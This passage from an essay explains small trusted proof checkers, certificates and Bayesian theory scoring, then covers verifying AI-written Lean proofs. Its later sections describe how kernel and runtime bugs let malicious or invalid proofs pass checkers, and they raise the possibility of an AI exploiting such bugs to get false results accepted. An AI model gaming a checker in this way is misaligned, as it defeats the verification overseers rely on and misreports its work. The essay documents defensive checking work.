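# Small trusted checkers for machine reasoning: the de Bruijn criterion, from proofs to probabilities

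## What is a small trusted checker, and what does it mean to score a theory?

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. A person, or now an AI system, writes the proof in a formal language in which every statement has one exact meaning. The program checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes far too many steps to do by hand in practice. Automath, which the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began in the late 1960s, was among the earliest proof assistants. Lean is now the most widely used among mathematicians.

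Mathematicians can accept a proof from a proof assistant without trusting whoever wrote it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in eleven days. Hales reports that the proof is 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody is going to read all of it, so confidence in the theorem rests on a much smaller program that checks the proof. The requirement that such a program be possible is called the de Bruijn criterion.

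Scientific theories do not have proofs in this sense, but they can have scores. Bayesian statistics, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, gives a rule for calculating how well a theory accounts for the data and for turning that into a probability that the theory is right. Because the score is calculated, people can check it.

### Finding an answer and checking one

In 1991 the company RSA published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered prizes to anyone who could find the primes. According to Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, the team that factored the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020 needed several months and thousands of computers. Stephen Weis factored the 270-digit RSA-896 on September 19, 2026, using Anthropic's model Claude. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that this took ten days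 and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to roughly 1,100 graphics chips running at once.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) announces the result on a page that contains little more than the number and its two factors. That is enough for anyone to check the result by multiplying the factors on a laptop and comparing the product with RSA-896, without having to trust Claude's reliability or Weis's honesty.

An even better example came earlier the same month, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted 130 digits on social media with the words "divides RSA-260". He said almost nothing about how he had found them, except that he had used pencil and paper, which may have been a joke. Reports conflicted on whether an AI had helped. Nobody needed to know how he had found the digits to check them, which, as Hall notes, took one division.

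(Nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow. If someone found a fast method tomorrow, multiplying the factors would confirm its answers just as well.)

A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects a finished piece of reasoning and does not search for one. A *certificate* is data supplied with an answer that lets a checker confirm the answer without repeating the search. With RSA-896, the factors are both the answer and the certificate. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives an example where the two differ: given a set of dots, some of them joined by lines, can you colour each dot red or green so that every line has a red end and a green end?

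An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying algorithm, as McConnell and colleagues call it, also returns a certificate that gives the reason for its answer. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of each line have different colours. If the answer is no, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, such as a triangle. If you colour the dots around the loop alternately red and green, you return to the first dot needing to give it the other colour, so no two-colouring can work. A theorem guarantees that every set of dots that cannot be two-coloured contains such a loop, but the user only needs to see why the loop in the certificate rules out a two-colouring.

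In general, the program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* together with a certificate *w*. The checker reads all three and accepts only if *w* shows that *y* is a correct output for *x*. The program may be arbitrarily complicated, and may even use an incorrect algorithm, but if it produces a wrong answer, a good checker rejects it. After a rejection, the user doesn't know whether the answer was wrong or only the certificate, but does know not to rely on the answer. McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred problems that have certifying algorithms, and acknowledge that for many others nobody has yet found a suitable certificate.

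A good checker is *sound*, meaning it never accepts a false result. Partial checks are easy to devise but usually unsound. For example, the factors of RSA-896 end in 919 and 489, whose product, 449,391, ends in the same three digits as RSA-896. A checker that compared only those three digits would be unsound because it would also accept many wrong pairs of numbers. Multiplying the factors in full and comparing all 270 digits is sound. A sound checker can still reject correct answers, and one that rejected everything would be sound but useless.

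Soundness in practice also depends on things outside the checker's code. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be correct. For RSA-896, it includes the multiplication program, the software that runs it, the processor, and the copy of RSA-896 that the user compares with the product. It does not include Claude or the 1,100 graphics chips. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give wrong answers to some divisions. When a check takes little computation, the user can easily guard against such faults by repeating it on another machine with another program.

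### The de Bruijn criterion

Like factorizations, mathematical proofs are easier to check than to find, but the difference is more extreme. No program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. Yet a program can always decide whether a given formal text is a proof of a given statement, because there are few rules and the program can check whether each step follows one of them. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk treat this contrast as the basis of the field.

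They then ask why anyone should believe a program that reports a proof to be correct, given that many programs are faulty. Their answer, which they credit to de Bruijn, is that a proof may take up several megabytes, but the program that verifies it stays small because it only has to check that the proof follows a handful of logical rules. A mathematician or logician can read such a program, and anyone who still has doubts can run the proof through a different checker that they trust. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it allows "the possibility of independent checking by a small program".

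The criterion requires a small checker because programmers often make mistakes. Wiedijk, in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, cites an estimate of around two bugs per thousand lines for production software, and about 0.1 even for the programs NASA uses on space missions. At two bugs per thousand lines, a 500-line checker would start with about one bug and a 500,000-line system with about a thousand. One person can reread 500 lines until they find the bug. Many proof assistants therefore let only one small part, the kernel, determine what counts as proved. If the kernel is correct, bugs elsewhere cannot lead the system to prove a falsehood.

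If one tool checks the product and a second tool checks the first, something has to check the second, and so on. *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) concludes that the last tool in the chain must be simple enough for people to judge directly.

Independence matters because someone who completely distrusts a proof can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that program and the logic itself. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes the script that a user types into a proof assistant, which is full of high-level commands, from the proof object, which is the complete low-level construction in the rules of the logic. An independent checker works on the proof object and ignores the script. The drawback is that proof objects can take an enormous amount of storage.

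Paulson also warns that a fully checked proof means nothing if the definitions or the statement of the theorem are wrong. He thinks this is a minor worry in pure mathematics, where the definitions are usually ready-made, but a major one when people formalise a real-world problem, because a formal definition never matches the world exactly. A scientific theory is a formalised real-world problem, so his warning applies to everything that follows.

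### Scoring two theories about a coin

Tao (2026) observes in *Math 2.0* that proofs are unusual among the products of research because they can be verified objectively. They also need no data from the world, whereas theories do. Still, the idea of extending this kind of checking beyond mathematics is old. *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, an article from the Automath archive, proposes calling programs of this type "justification systems", partly because the material they can check may go beyond what people now call mathematics.

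Suppose someone tosses a coin three times and it lands heads every time. Theory A is that the coin is fair. Theory B is that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of landing heads, with *p* equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

The *likelihood* is the probability that a theory assigns to the observed data once any unknown numbers in the theory are fixed. Theory A has no unknown numbers, and its likelihood is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8.

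Theory B has one. If *p* is 0.5 the likelihood is 1/8 again. If *p* is 0.9 it is 0.729, and in general it is *p*³. But nobody observes *p*. It is a *latent variable*, a quantity in the theory that is not observed and must be averaged over. The result of the averaging is the *marginal likelihood*, the score used to compare theories. Since every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average is an integral:

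∫₀¹ *p*³ d*p* = 1/4

Picking the best value of *p* instead of averaging would give a perfect score, since the likelihood is 1 at *p* = 1. Theory B allows any value of *p*, though, and most values make three heads in a row fairly unlikely. Averaging includes those values, so the theory scores lower for being vague.

To get from scores to beliefs one more ingredient is needed, the *prior*: the probability of each theory before the data come in. Say it is 1/2 for each. The *posterior* is the probability after the data are taken into account. Bayes' rule says to multiply each prior by the corresponding marginal likelihood and then rescale so that the results add up to one:

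P(B | three heads) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/8) = 2/3

So the probability of Theory B rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and that of Theory A falls to 1/3. The uniform spread over *p* is also a prior, within Theory B, and a different choice of spread would have changed the 1/4.

### The same theory as a program

A *probabilistic program* is a program that draws random values and conditions on data, and so defines a statistical model. Theory B, with the three heads included, takes four lines:

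```
p = sample(Uniform(0, 1))
observe(Bernoulli(p), heads)
observe(Bernoulli(p), heads)
observe(Bernoulli(p), heads)
```

The first line draws a value of *p* at random. `Bernoulli(p)` stands for one toss that lands heads with probability *p*. Each run of the program starts with weight 1, and each `observe` line multiplies that weight by the probability of the outcome written there. A run that draws 0.5 finishes with weight 0.125, and a run that draws 0.9 finishes with 0.729. The average weight over all possible runs is the marginal likelihood, 1/4. School calculus is enough for these four lines, but programs with loops and many continuous quantities need a more careful mathematical account of what they mean.

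The program also fixes a probability for data that did not occur. Replace the recorded outcomes with heads, heads, tails and the weight becomes *p*²(1 − *p*), which averages to 1/12. Three tosses can come out in eight ways, and the two theories divide their probability among them like this:

| Outcome | Number of sequences | Theory A, each | Theory B, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
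| Two heads, one tail | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| One head, two tails | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Three tails | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Both columns sum to one. For Theory B, the sum is 1/4 + 3/12 + 3/12 + 1/4 = 1. A model with this property is *normalised*. The sums must equal one here because, for any fixed *p*, the eight probabilities add up to (*p* + (1 − *p*))³ = 1, and averaging over *p* keeps the total at 1.

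The comparison is fair because both theories are normalised, meaning that each one's probabilities for the eight possible sequences sum to one. Theory B gives three heads twice the probability that Theory A does, so it has less left for mixed sequences. If the tosses had come out heads, heads, tails, Theory B would have scored 1/12 and Theory A 1/8, giving Theory A a posterior of 3/5. A program that reported 1/4 for all eight sequences would beat Theory A whatever happened, but its probabilities would sum to two, so its score would be meaningless.

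### What there is to check

Some of this is much like factoring, because finding an integral can take ingenuity while confirming one is often mechanical. Someone who asserts that the marginal likelihood of Theory B is 1/4 can supply *p*⁴/4 as a certificate. The checker differentiates *p*⁴/4 to get *p*³, subtracts the certificate's value at 0 from its value at 1 to get 1/4, and accepts. The check is the same no matter who proposed *p*⁴/4 or how they found it.

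Other parts are not like factoring. We can add a Theory C, that the coin has heads on both sides. Its likelihood is 1, and with equal priors on the three theories its posterior is 8/11, which leaves 2/11 for Theory B and 1/11 for Theory A. The scores of 1/4 and 1/8 are still correct, and Theory B is still twice as probable as Theory A. But the figure of 2/3 for Theory B assumed that A and B were the only theories, and checking the integral could not have revealed that one was missing.

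Real theories are also much longer than four lines, and an AI may write them. Yoshua Bengio and his organisation LawZero have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how probable statements and theories are without pursuing goals of its own. If each theory were written as an explicit probabilistic program, could an untrusted system propose the theories and their scores, and could a program small enough for a person to read then check those scores?

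## How does a small proof checker make untrusted reasoning safe to accept?

A program can check a proof only if it can break the proof into parts. Many proof assistants therefore write each proof as a *proof term*, an expression that combines named assumptions much as an arithmetic expression combines numbers. Each proof term has a type, which is the statement it proves. A proof checker checks these types in the same way that a compiler checks types in an ordinary program, for example to stop a programmer from adding a number to a name.

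### Three rules and two short proofs

Suppose `h1` is a proof of A and `h2` is a proof of "A implies B". Then `h2 h1`, meaning `h2` applied to `h1`, is a proof term for B, because a proof of "A implies B" is treated as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

The checker needs three rules:

1. Lookup: a name proves whatever statement the list of assumptions gives for it.
2. Application: if `f` proves "X implies Y" and `a` proves X, then `f a` proves Y.
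3. Abstraction: if `t` proves Y on the temporary assumption that `p` proves X, then `fun p : X => t` proves "X implies Y".

Given `h2 h1`, the checker looks up `h2` and gets "A implies B", then looks up `h1` and gets A. This matches the part before "implies", so the checker returns B. If someone writes the term in the wrong order, as `h1 h2`, the checker looks up `h1` and gets A, which is not an implication, so it rejects the term.

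"A implies A" can be proved without assumptions. Its proof term is `fun p : A => p`. The checker temporarily records that `p` proves A, looks up the `p` after the arrow, gets A, and concludes that the term proves "A implies A". If someone submits the same term as a proof of "A implies B", the checker again derives "A implies A", finds that it doesn't match the claimed statement, and rejects the submission.

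Longer proofs use the same rules more times. If `f` proves "A implies B" and `g` proves "B implies C", then `fun p : A => g (f p)` proves "A implies C". If `f` and `g` are swapped, the checker rejects `g p`, because `g` takes a proof of B and `p` is a proof of A.

Each rule leads from true statements only to true statements, so a term that passes cannot prove anything false from true assumptions, however long it is and whoever wrote it. The user has to control the rules and the statement, and the untrusted party may supply only the proof term. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003), which defines "implies" by essentially the same application and abstraction rules, shows that without this restriction, anyone could add a constant called `invalid`, declare it a proof of every formula, and prove "false" in one step.

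### Storing the proof or only the theorem

De Bruijn's Automath, which he started in 1967, was the first practical system to treat proofs this way. Its users wrote out and kept the whole proof so that anyone could check it again later. In 1976 L. S. van Benthem Jutting finished translating Edmund Landau's textbook *Foundations of Analysis* into Automath. Wiedijk later wrote a new Automath checker. *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (Färber, 2021) notes that it can verify the same book.

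Keeping whole proofs was expensive. In 1972 Robin Milner built a proof assistant at Stanford called LCF, on a computer with little more than one megabyte of memory that dozens of researchers shared. Proofs quickly filled it up. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to carry out every step of a proof but remember only the theorem. Paulson quotes Mike Gordon's comparison with a lecturer who has a small blackboard and rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the rest. (As Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, points out, "LCF-style" refers to the Edinburgh design, so Stanford LCF was not LCF-style.)

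Milner's Edinburgh LCF used a protected data type to guarantee that every theorem had been proved, even though the proof was not kept. In ML, the system's programming language, theorems have the type `thm`. Only a few functions in the kernel can create a value of this type, and each carries out one rule of the logic. The function for the application rule takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem A, and returns the theorem B, or an error if the two do not match. ML rejects any other code that tries to make a `thm` directly. At worst, a huge search program full of bugs can fail or prove a true theorem that nobody wanted. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the preface to the 1979 book on the system: "This security releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs".

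Automath type-checks the proof itself, whereas ML type-checks the program that produces the proof.

Paulson thinks the LCF design makes stored proofs unnecessary. He argues that proofs have grown as fast as computer memory, so it is still easy to run out, and users of systems that do store proofs rely on many tricks to keep them small. He also doubts that an independent checker would convince a sceptical mathematician, who would see only more code. He would rather give the mathematician a readable proof script, which can even reveal a wrong definition when the steps don't go as the reader expects. He grants that a sceptic has to trust an LCF kernel, since it produces no certificate that anyone else could check.

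Proofs are worth rechecking because real kernels are messier than their designs. Isabelle is an LCF-style system, but its developers made the kernel multithreaded for speed, and Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, report that this once caused a soundness problem. They wrote a separate checker for Isabelle's proof terms instead of trying to verify the fast kernel, and proved in Isabelle that the checker accepts only what the logic allows. It is slow and so far handles only moderately sized collections of theorems. Kernel bugs still occur. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean team on one that they fixed in July 2026.

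Unlike the protected type, a stored proof also guards against bugs in the kernel, but only if someone runs a second checker on it. It also lets a recipient check a stranger's proof without running any of the stranger's programs.

### How small the checkers are, and who pays for it

Färber counted the lines of code in several checkers, leaving out comments and blank lines:

| Checker | Lines | Language |
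|---|---|---|
| A small verifier for Metamath | 308 | Python |
| Kernel of HOL Light | 396 | OCaml |
| Kernel of Kontroli, Färber's own checker | 642 | Rust |
| Checker by Appel and colleagues | 803 | C |
| Wiedijk's Automath checker | 3,048 | C |
| Kernel of Dedukti | 3,470 | OCaml |

A person can read any of these, though the counts do not all cover the same things. The figure for Kontroli leaves out 526 lines that read the input, and the figure for HOL Light leaves out 2,753 lines that extend the syntax of OCaml. The smallest checker Färber found has only 98 lines because it is written in λProlog, a language that already provides much of what a checker needs. Its trusted base is much larger. Chihani, Miller and Renaud, who describe the approach behind it in *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*, say that users must also trust the λProlog implementation, the compilers,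 the garbage collectors and the processor. By contrast, Appel and colleagues avoided library functions, apart from two calls to the operating system.

A small checker makes more work for whoever writes the proof, since they have to spell out steps a human reader would fill in. The *de Bruijn factor* measures this extra work as the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary proof. If a one-page textbook proof takes four pages in a proof assistant, the factor is four. Wiedijk refined the measure by compressing both texts first, so that long variable names do not inflate it.

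The proof term sent to the kernel can be far longer than the text its author typed. One remedy is to leave routine calculations out of the proof and have the checker redo them. Chihani and colleagues call this the Poincaré principle, and warn that every kind of calculation added to the checker enlarges the trusted base. Sometimes the addition is well worth it. Appel and colleagues added 55 lines of C for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, which let them avoid millions of lines of axioms such as "456 + 25 = 481".

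### Programs that come with a proof

The same arrangement works for software from untrusted sources. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a method, called proof-carrying code, for letting an operating system run other people's machine code at full speed without risking its own memory. The "kernel" in the title is the core of the operating system, not of a proof assistant.

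First the operating system publishes a safety policy. In one example, a program receives the address of a table entry consisting of a tag and a data word. The program may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. A procedure then goes through the machine code from the last instruction to the first and builds a logical formula. Each instruction that reads memory adds the condition that the address is safe to read, and each one that writes adds the condition that the address is safe to write. The programmer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code. The operating system checks the proof once and then runs the code with no further safety checks.

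Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out which network traffic an application should receive. Checking each proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made safe by the other methods they tested. If someone tampered with the code in transit, the check would catch it unless the altered code also obeyed the policy and was therefore safe to run.

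The logic checker was small, but the rest of the trusted base was large. In *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, Wu, Appel and Stump (2003) report that the trusted base of a later system by Necula had about 26,000 lines of code, 23,000 of them in the procedure that builds the formula. They also report that other researchers had found one of that system's rules unsound.

Appel and colleagues got rid of the procedure and reasoned about the machine code directly. Their trusted base had 2,668 lines, made up of the checker's 803 lines in the table and 1,865 lines of axioms and definitions, including 1,005 on what a Sparc processor's instructions do. So even in a system built to be as small as possible, more than two thirds of the trusted lines were outside the checker, where Paulson's warning about wrong definitions applies.

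The proofs also grew to around a thousand times the size of the program, compared with only about four times in an earlier format of Necula's. Wu and colleagues shortened them again by letting the sender supply shortcut rules, each with a proof that it is sound. The checker verifies those proofs, then accepts short arguments that use the rules. This added only 366 lines to the trusted base, because nobody has to trust the rules themselves.

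### Proofs that a puzzle has no solution

The largest certificates come from SAT solvers. These programs take a list of *clauses*, each offering several alternatives of which at least one must hold, and look for a way to make every variable true or false that satisfies all of them. If there is a solution, the solution is the certificate. If there is none, the solver has to prove it. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, gives a small example, here with the variables renamed:

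| Line | Clause | Lines cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b or c | given |
| 2 | a or b or not c | given |
| 3 | a or not b | given |
| 4 | not a or b | given |
| 5 | not a or not b or c | given |
| 6 | not a or not b or not c | given |
| 7 | a or b | 1, 2 |
| 8 | a | 7, 3 |
| 9 | not a or not b | 5, 6 |
| 10 | not a | 9, 4 |
| 11 | (no alternatives left) | 8, 10 |

To check line 7, the checker assumes it is false, which makes both a and b false. Line 1 then forces c to be true, which makes line 2 false. So line 7 must hold. For line 8, the checker assumes a is false. Line 7 then forces b to be true, which makes line 3 false. Lines 9 and 10 work the same way. Line 11 is an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, and it follows because lines 8 and 10 contradict each other. The six original clauses therefore have no solution.

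If line 7 cited lines 1 and 3, the checker would reject it. With a and b both false, line 3 holds, so there is no contradiction. Line 7 would still be true, but the certificate would not show it.

The usual format for such proofs, DRAT, lists the added clauses without the citations, so a checker has to search for the lines it needs. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, explain that this search slows a checker down and makes it harder to verify. The LRAT format adds the citations, and the checker just follows them. Their own checker, cake_lpr, accepts LRAT proofs, and they proved its correctness right down to the machine code that the processor runs. That takes the compiler out of the trusted base. The hardware and the connection to the operating system stay in it. (Researchers have also developed certificates for counting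 solutions, which is closer to calculating a probability.)

Proofs of this kind can be very large. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that however the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are divided into two groups, at least one group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². The search took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run, which split the problem into a million cases and passed every one through a formally verified checker. In that run, solving took 508 days of processor time, adding the citations took 871, and checking took 2,608.

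Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) reports that solving another colouring problem took 14 years of processor time and checking the two-petabyte proof took 36. The benefit of checking is that the checker only repeats one simple operation, whereas the solver is a large, heavily tuned program that its authors keep changing. In the million-case run, the checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

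Szeider's tool imports these proofs into Lean by reading the certificate while the solver is still producing it, checking each block, and keeping only the clauses that later steps may need. Szeider used it to import 174 terabytes of certificates for a geometry problem without storing any of them. A garbled or malicious stream can make the check fail but cannot produce a false theorem. But Lean's kernel accepts the result of compiled code instead of replaying the steps itself, so Lean's compiler becomes part of the trusted base. Checking the result again also requires rerunning the solver, because no proof is stored.

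### The conditions that make it work

Four conditions hold in all these cases. First, the rules are fixed before the proof arrives. Wu and colleagues let the sender add shortcuts, but only those the sender can prove from the existing rules.

Each step must also be local, meaning that the checker can verify it from the few lines the step cites. The memory needed can therefore stay small as the proof grows, and different machines can check a million cases in any order.

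The certificate must also be finite and complete. Failure to find a counterexample may be good evidence for a claim, but it does not give the checker a complete proof to check.

Finally, no later fact can undo a valid proof. If someone discovers tomorrow that A is false, `h2 h1` still shows that B follows from the two assumptions. In SAT proofs, however, adding clauses to the original formula can invalidate individual steps. Take a formula whose only clause is "a or b". DRAT and LRAT both allow a solver to add the clause "a", even though it does not follow from the formula. They allow this because if the formula has any solution, it has one with a true. If someone then adds "not a" to the original formula, it still has a solution, with a false and b true, but the solver's extra clause would exclude it. The formats remain sound because the original clauses cannot change once the proof begins,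 and because the checker compares a step like this with every clause that could conflict with it. Once the checker has confirmed that a formula has no solution, adding more clauses cannot give it one.

A posterior probability does not have this kind of permanence, as the arrival of Theory C showed in the coin example.

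## How far can a checked proof be trusted when an AI wrote it?

A checker with a bug can accept an invalid proof. This mattered less when people wrote the proofs, because a mathematician who gets stuck is unlikely to stumble on such a bug. But AI systems are good at finding flaws in software, and they now write proofs too long for anyone to read. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the user. It puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group.

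Trust in a checked proof depends on whether the checker is correct and whether the theorem it checked is the one people have in mind. Even a perfect checker would not settle the second question.

### Bugs in the kernel

During 2026 people using Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. On 22 July Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, though, where simpler attacks were already possible.

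Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has found an exception. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

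The disproof was invalid, as Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. The Lean team had a fix an hour later.

The bug was in how the kernel handled definitions of new types. A Lean user can define a tree, for example, as a node that carries a list of smaller trees. The type "list of trees" then appears inside the definition of a tree, and the kernel replaces this nested type with an auxiliary type it generates. Some types have a parameter that their definition never uses. When such a type was nested, the unused parameter dropped out of the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could supply a meaningless expression as that parameter and derive False from it.

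Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the meaningless expression, so an attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls suggestions to restrict such programs misguided, because nobody is supposed to have to trust the front end. An attacker could also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had a different bug. When an expression extracted one component of a structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and the current version no longer had it, but the Collatz proof passed a week-old version. The one place in the proof that Lean's kernel did not check contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

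A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, would not have helped. Checkers are independent only to the extent that they don't share code, and lean4lean's code for this part was a port of the official kernel's, with the same bug.

### Is a second checker worth having?

Paulson (2026) took the Collatz affair as confirmation of his case against stored proofs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he wrote that he knew of no instance where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

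De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, describes such instances. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found more programming mistakes, which took six patches to fix, and nanoda caught every one. That answers Paulson's point about the record, although people found these bugs by attacking the kernel on purpose. De Moura mentions no case where nanoda exposed a false theorem that someone had been relying on.

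A second checker protects better against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. A proof that is wrong by accident would get through both checkers only if it hit an unrelated bug in each, which is very unlikely. An attacker, however, can look for a bug in each checker and build one proof that exploits both. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warn of this. A second checker still makes the attack harder if users keep both up to date.

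Paulson's other argument holds up better. He blames the bug on the size of the kernel: Lean's includes the machinery for nested types, and Rocq's includes pattern matching and recursive functions, which he says caused a number of its soundness bugs. In set theory or in the simpler logic of the HOL systems, users can build all of these from a few basic axioms. The construction is tedious, but it stays outside the kernel. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares about soundness above all, and mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, as the ultimate choice. (He admits that his own Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.)

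Nobody seems to have caught an AI cheating by exploiting a bug in a proof checker on its own initiative. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without someone explicitly asking it to. He has only seen publicity stunts that made it look that way. The bugs were real, however, and AI was finding them quickly.

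### Checkers with their own proofs

The obvious remedy is to prove that the checker is sound. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents Carneiro's checker as a step towards this. It acknowledges reasons not to write a truly independent checker in Lean, but notes that because Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, people can use it to prove theorems about a checker written in Lean. By the summer of 2026, Carneiro's proof did not yet cover the part with the bug. De Moura thinks that finishing the proof would have revealed the bug.

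Rather than wait, Breitner asked Claude on July 30 to build a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a simple proof system for set theory. The set [e] represents the Lean expression *e*. If the checker simplified *e* to *e′*, it had to prove that [e] = [e′]. If it determined that *e* had type *t*, it had to prove that [e] is a member of [t]. This is the LCF design again, with set theory as the trusted logic.

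The result could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. A useful by-product was a tool that can construct any of Lean's inductive types, including nested ones, from a handful of basic ones, with proofs that the expected rules hold. This is much the same tedious work that Paulson recommends, but done by an AI.

Breitner's next checker, con-leche, needs no justification for each step because a single proof covers every run. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). In such a model, types correspond to sets and proofs to their members. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept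 a proof of False.

The proof rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz affair, and it doesn't slow the checker down. On all of Mathlib, con-leche executes about 69% as many instructions as the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

It does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, or the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and large numbers while a Lean program runs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated what can go wrong there. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny, nonsensical proof with Lean's blue check marks next to it. The trick exploited a flaw in a low-level function for cutting pieces out of text, not in the kernel's rules. The company had found the flaw while testing GPT-5.6 on code review, and it was present in all stable versions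 of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Tan and colleagues dealt with this problem in their SAT checker by verifying the machine code itself. Breitner, on the Lean team, took a shorter route by using AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proving that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-leche and con-ron use different compilers and runtimes, so a false theorem could get past both checkers only if both sets of tools failed, and the same bug is very unlikely to exist in each.

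Lean now includes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that exports a proof and runs it through nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a special build of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas the normal build might give a wrong answer.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These tools were soon used to check an important proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long and written in Lean. The hypothesis, a central problem in number theory since 1859, says where the zeta function equals zero. A day later, the Lean community certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

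Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the details of many of the checks, which he ran with Claude Code. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. It contains no executable Lean source, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not reach the checkers. Together with the community's statement, his results give this picture:

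| Checker | Written in | Proved sound? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel | C++ | No | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Rust | No | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | In progress | Accepted all modules |
| con-leche | Lean | Yes | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | Yes, through con-leche | Accepted |

Five modules initially exceeded lean4lean's default step limit but passed once Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one of the types in the proof. A sound checker should give no verdict on a proof it cannot handle. A newer con-leche accepted the proof the same day, and the community's statement lists con-ron among the checkers that accepted it.

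The separate checkers mattered because Alpöge's library was compiled with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the flaw that Trail of Bits found. Blue check marks alone would therefore have been weak evidence. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, and Sutherland's instructions build con-leche with the later Lean 4.36.0.

Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, a proof could assume what it was supposed to prove, as the constant `invalid` does in the example by Appel and colleagues.

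### What still has to be trusted

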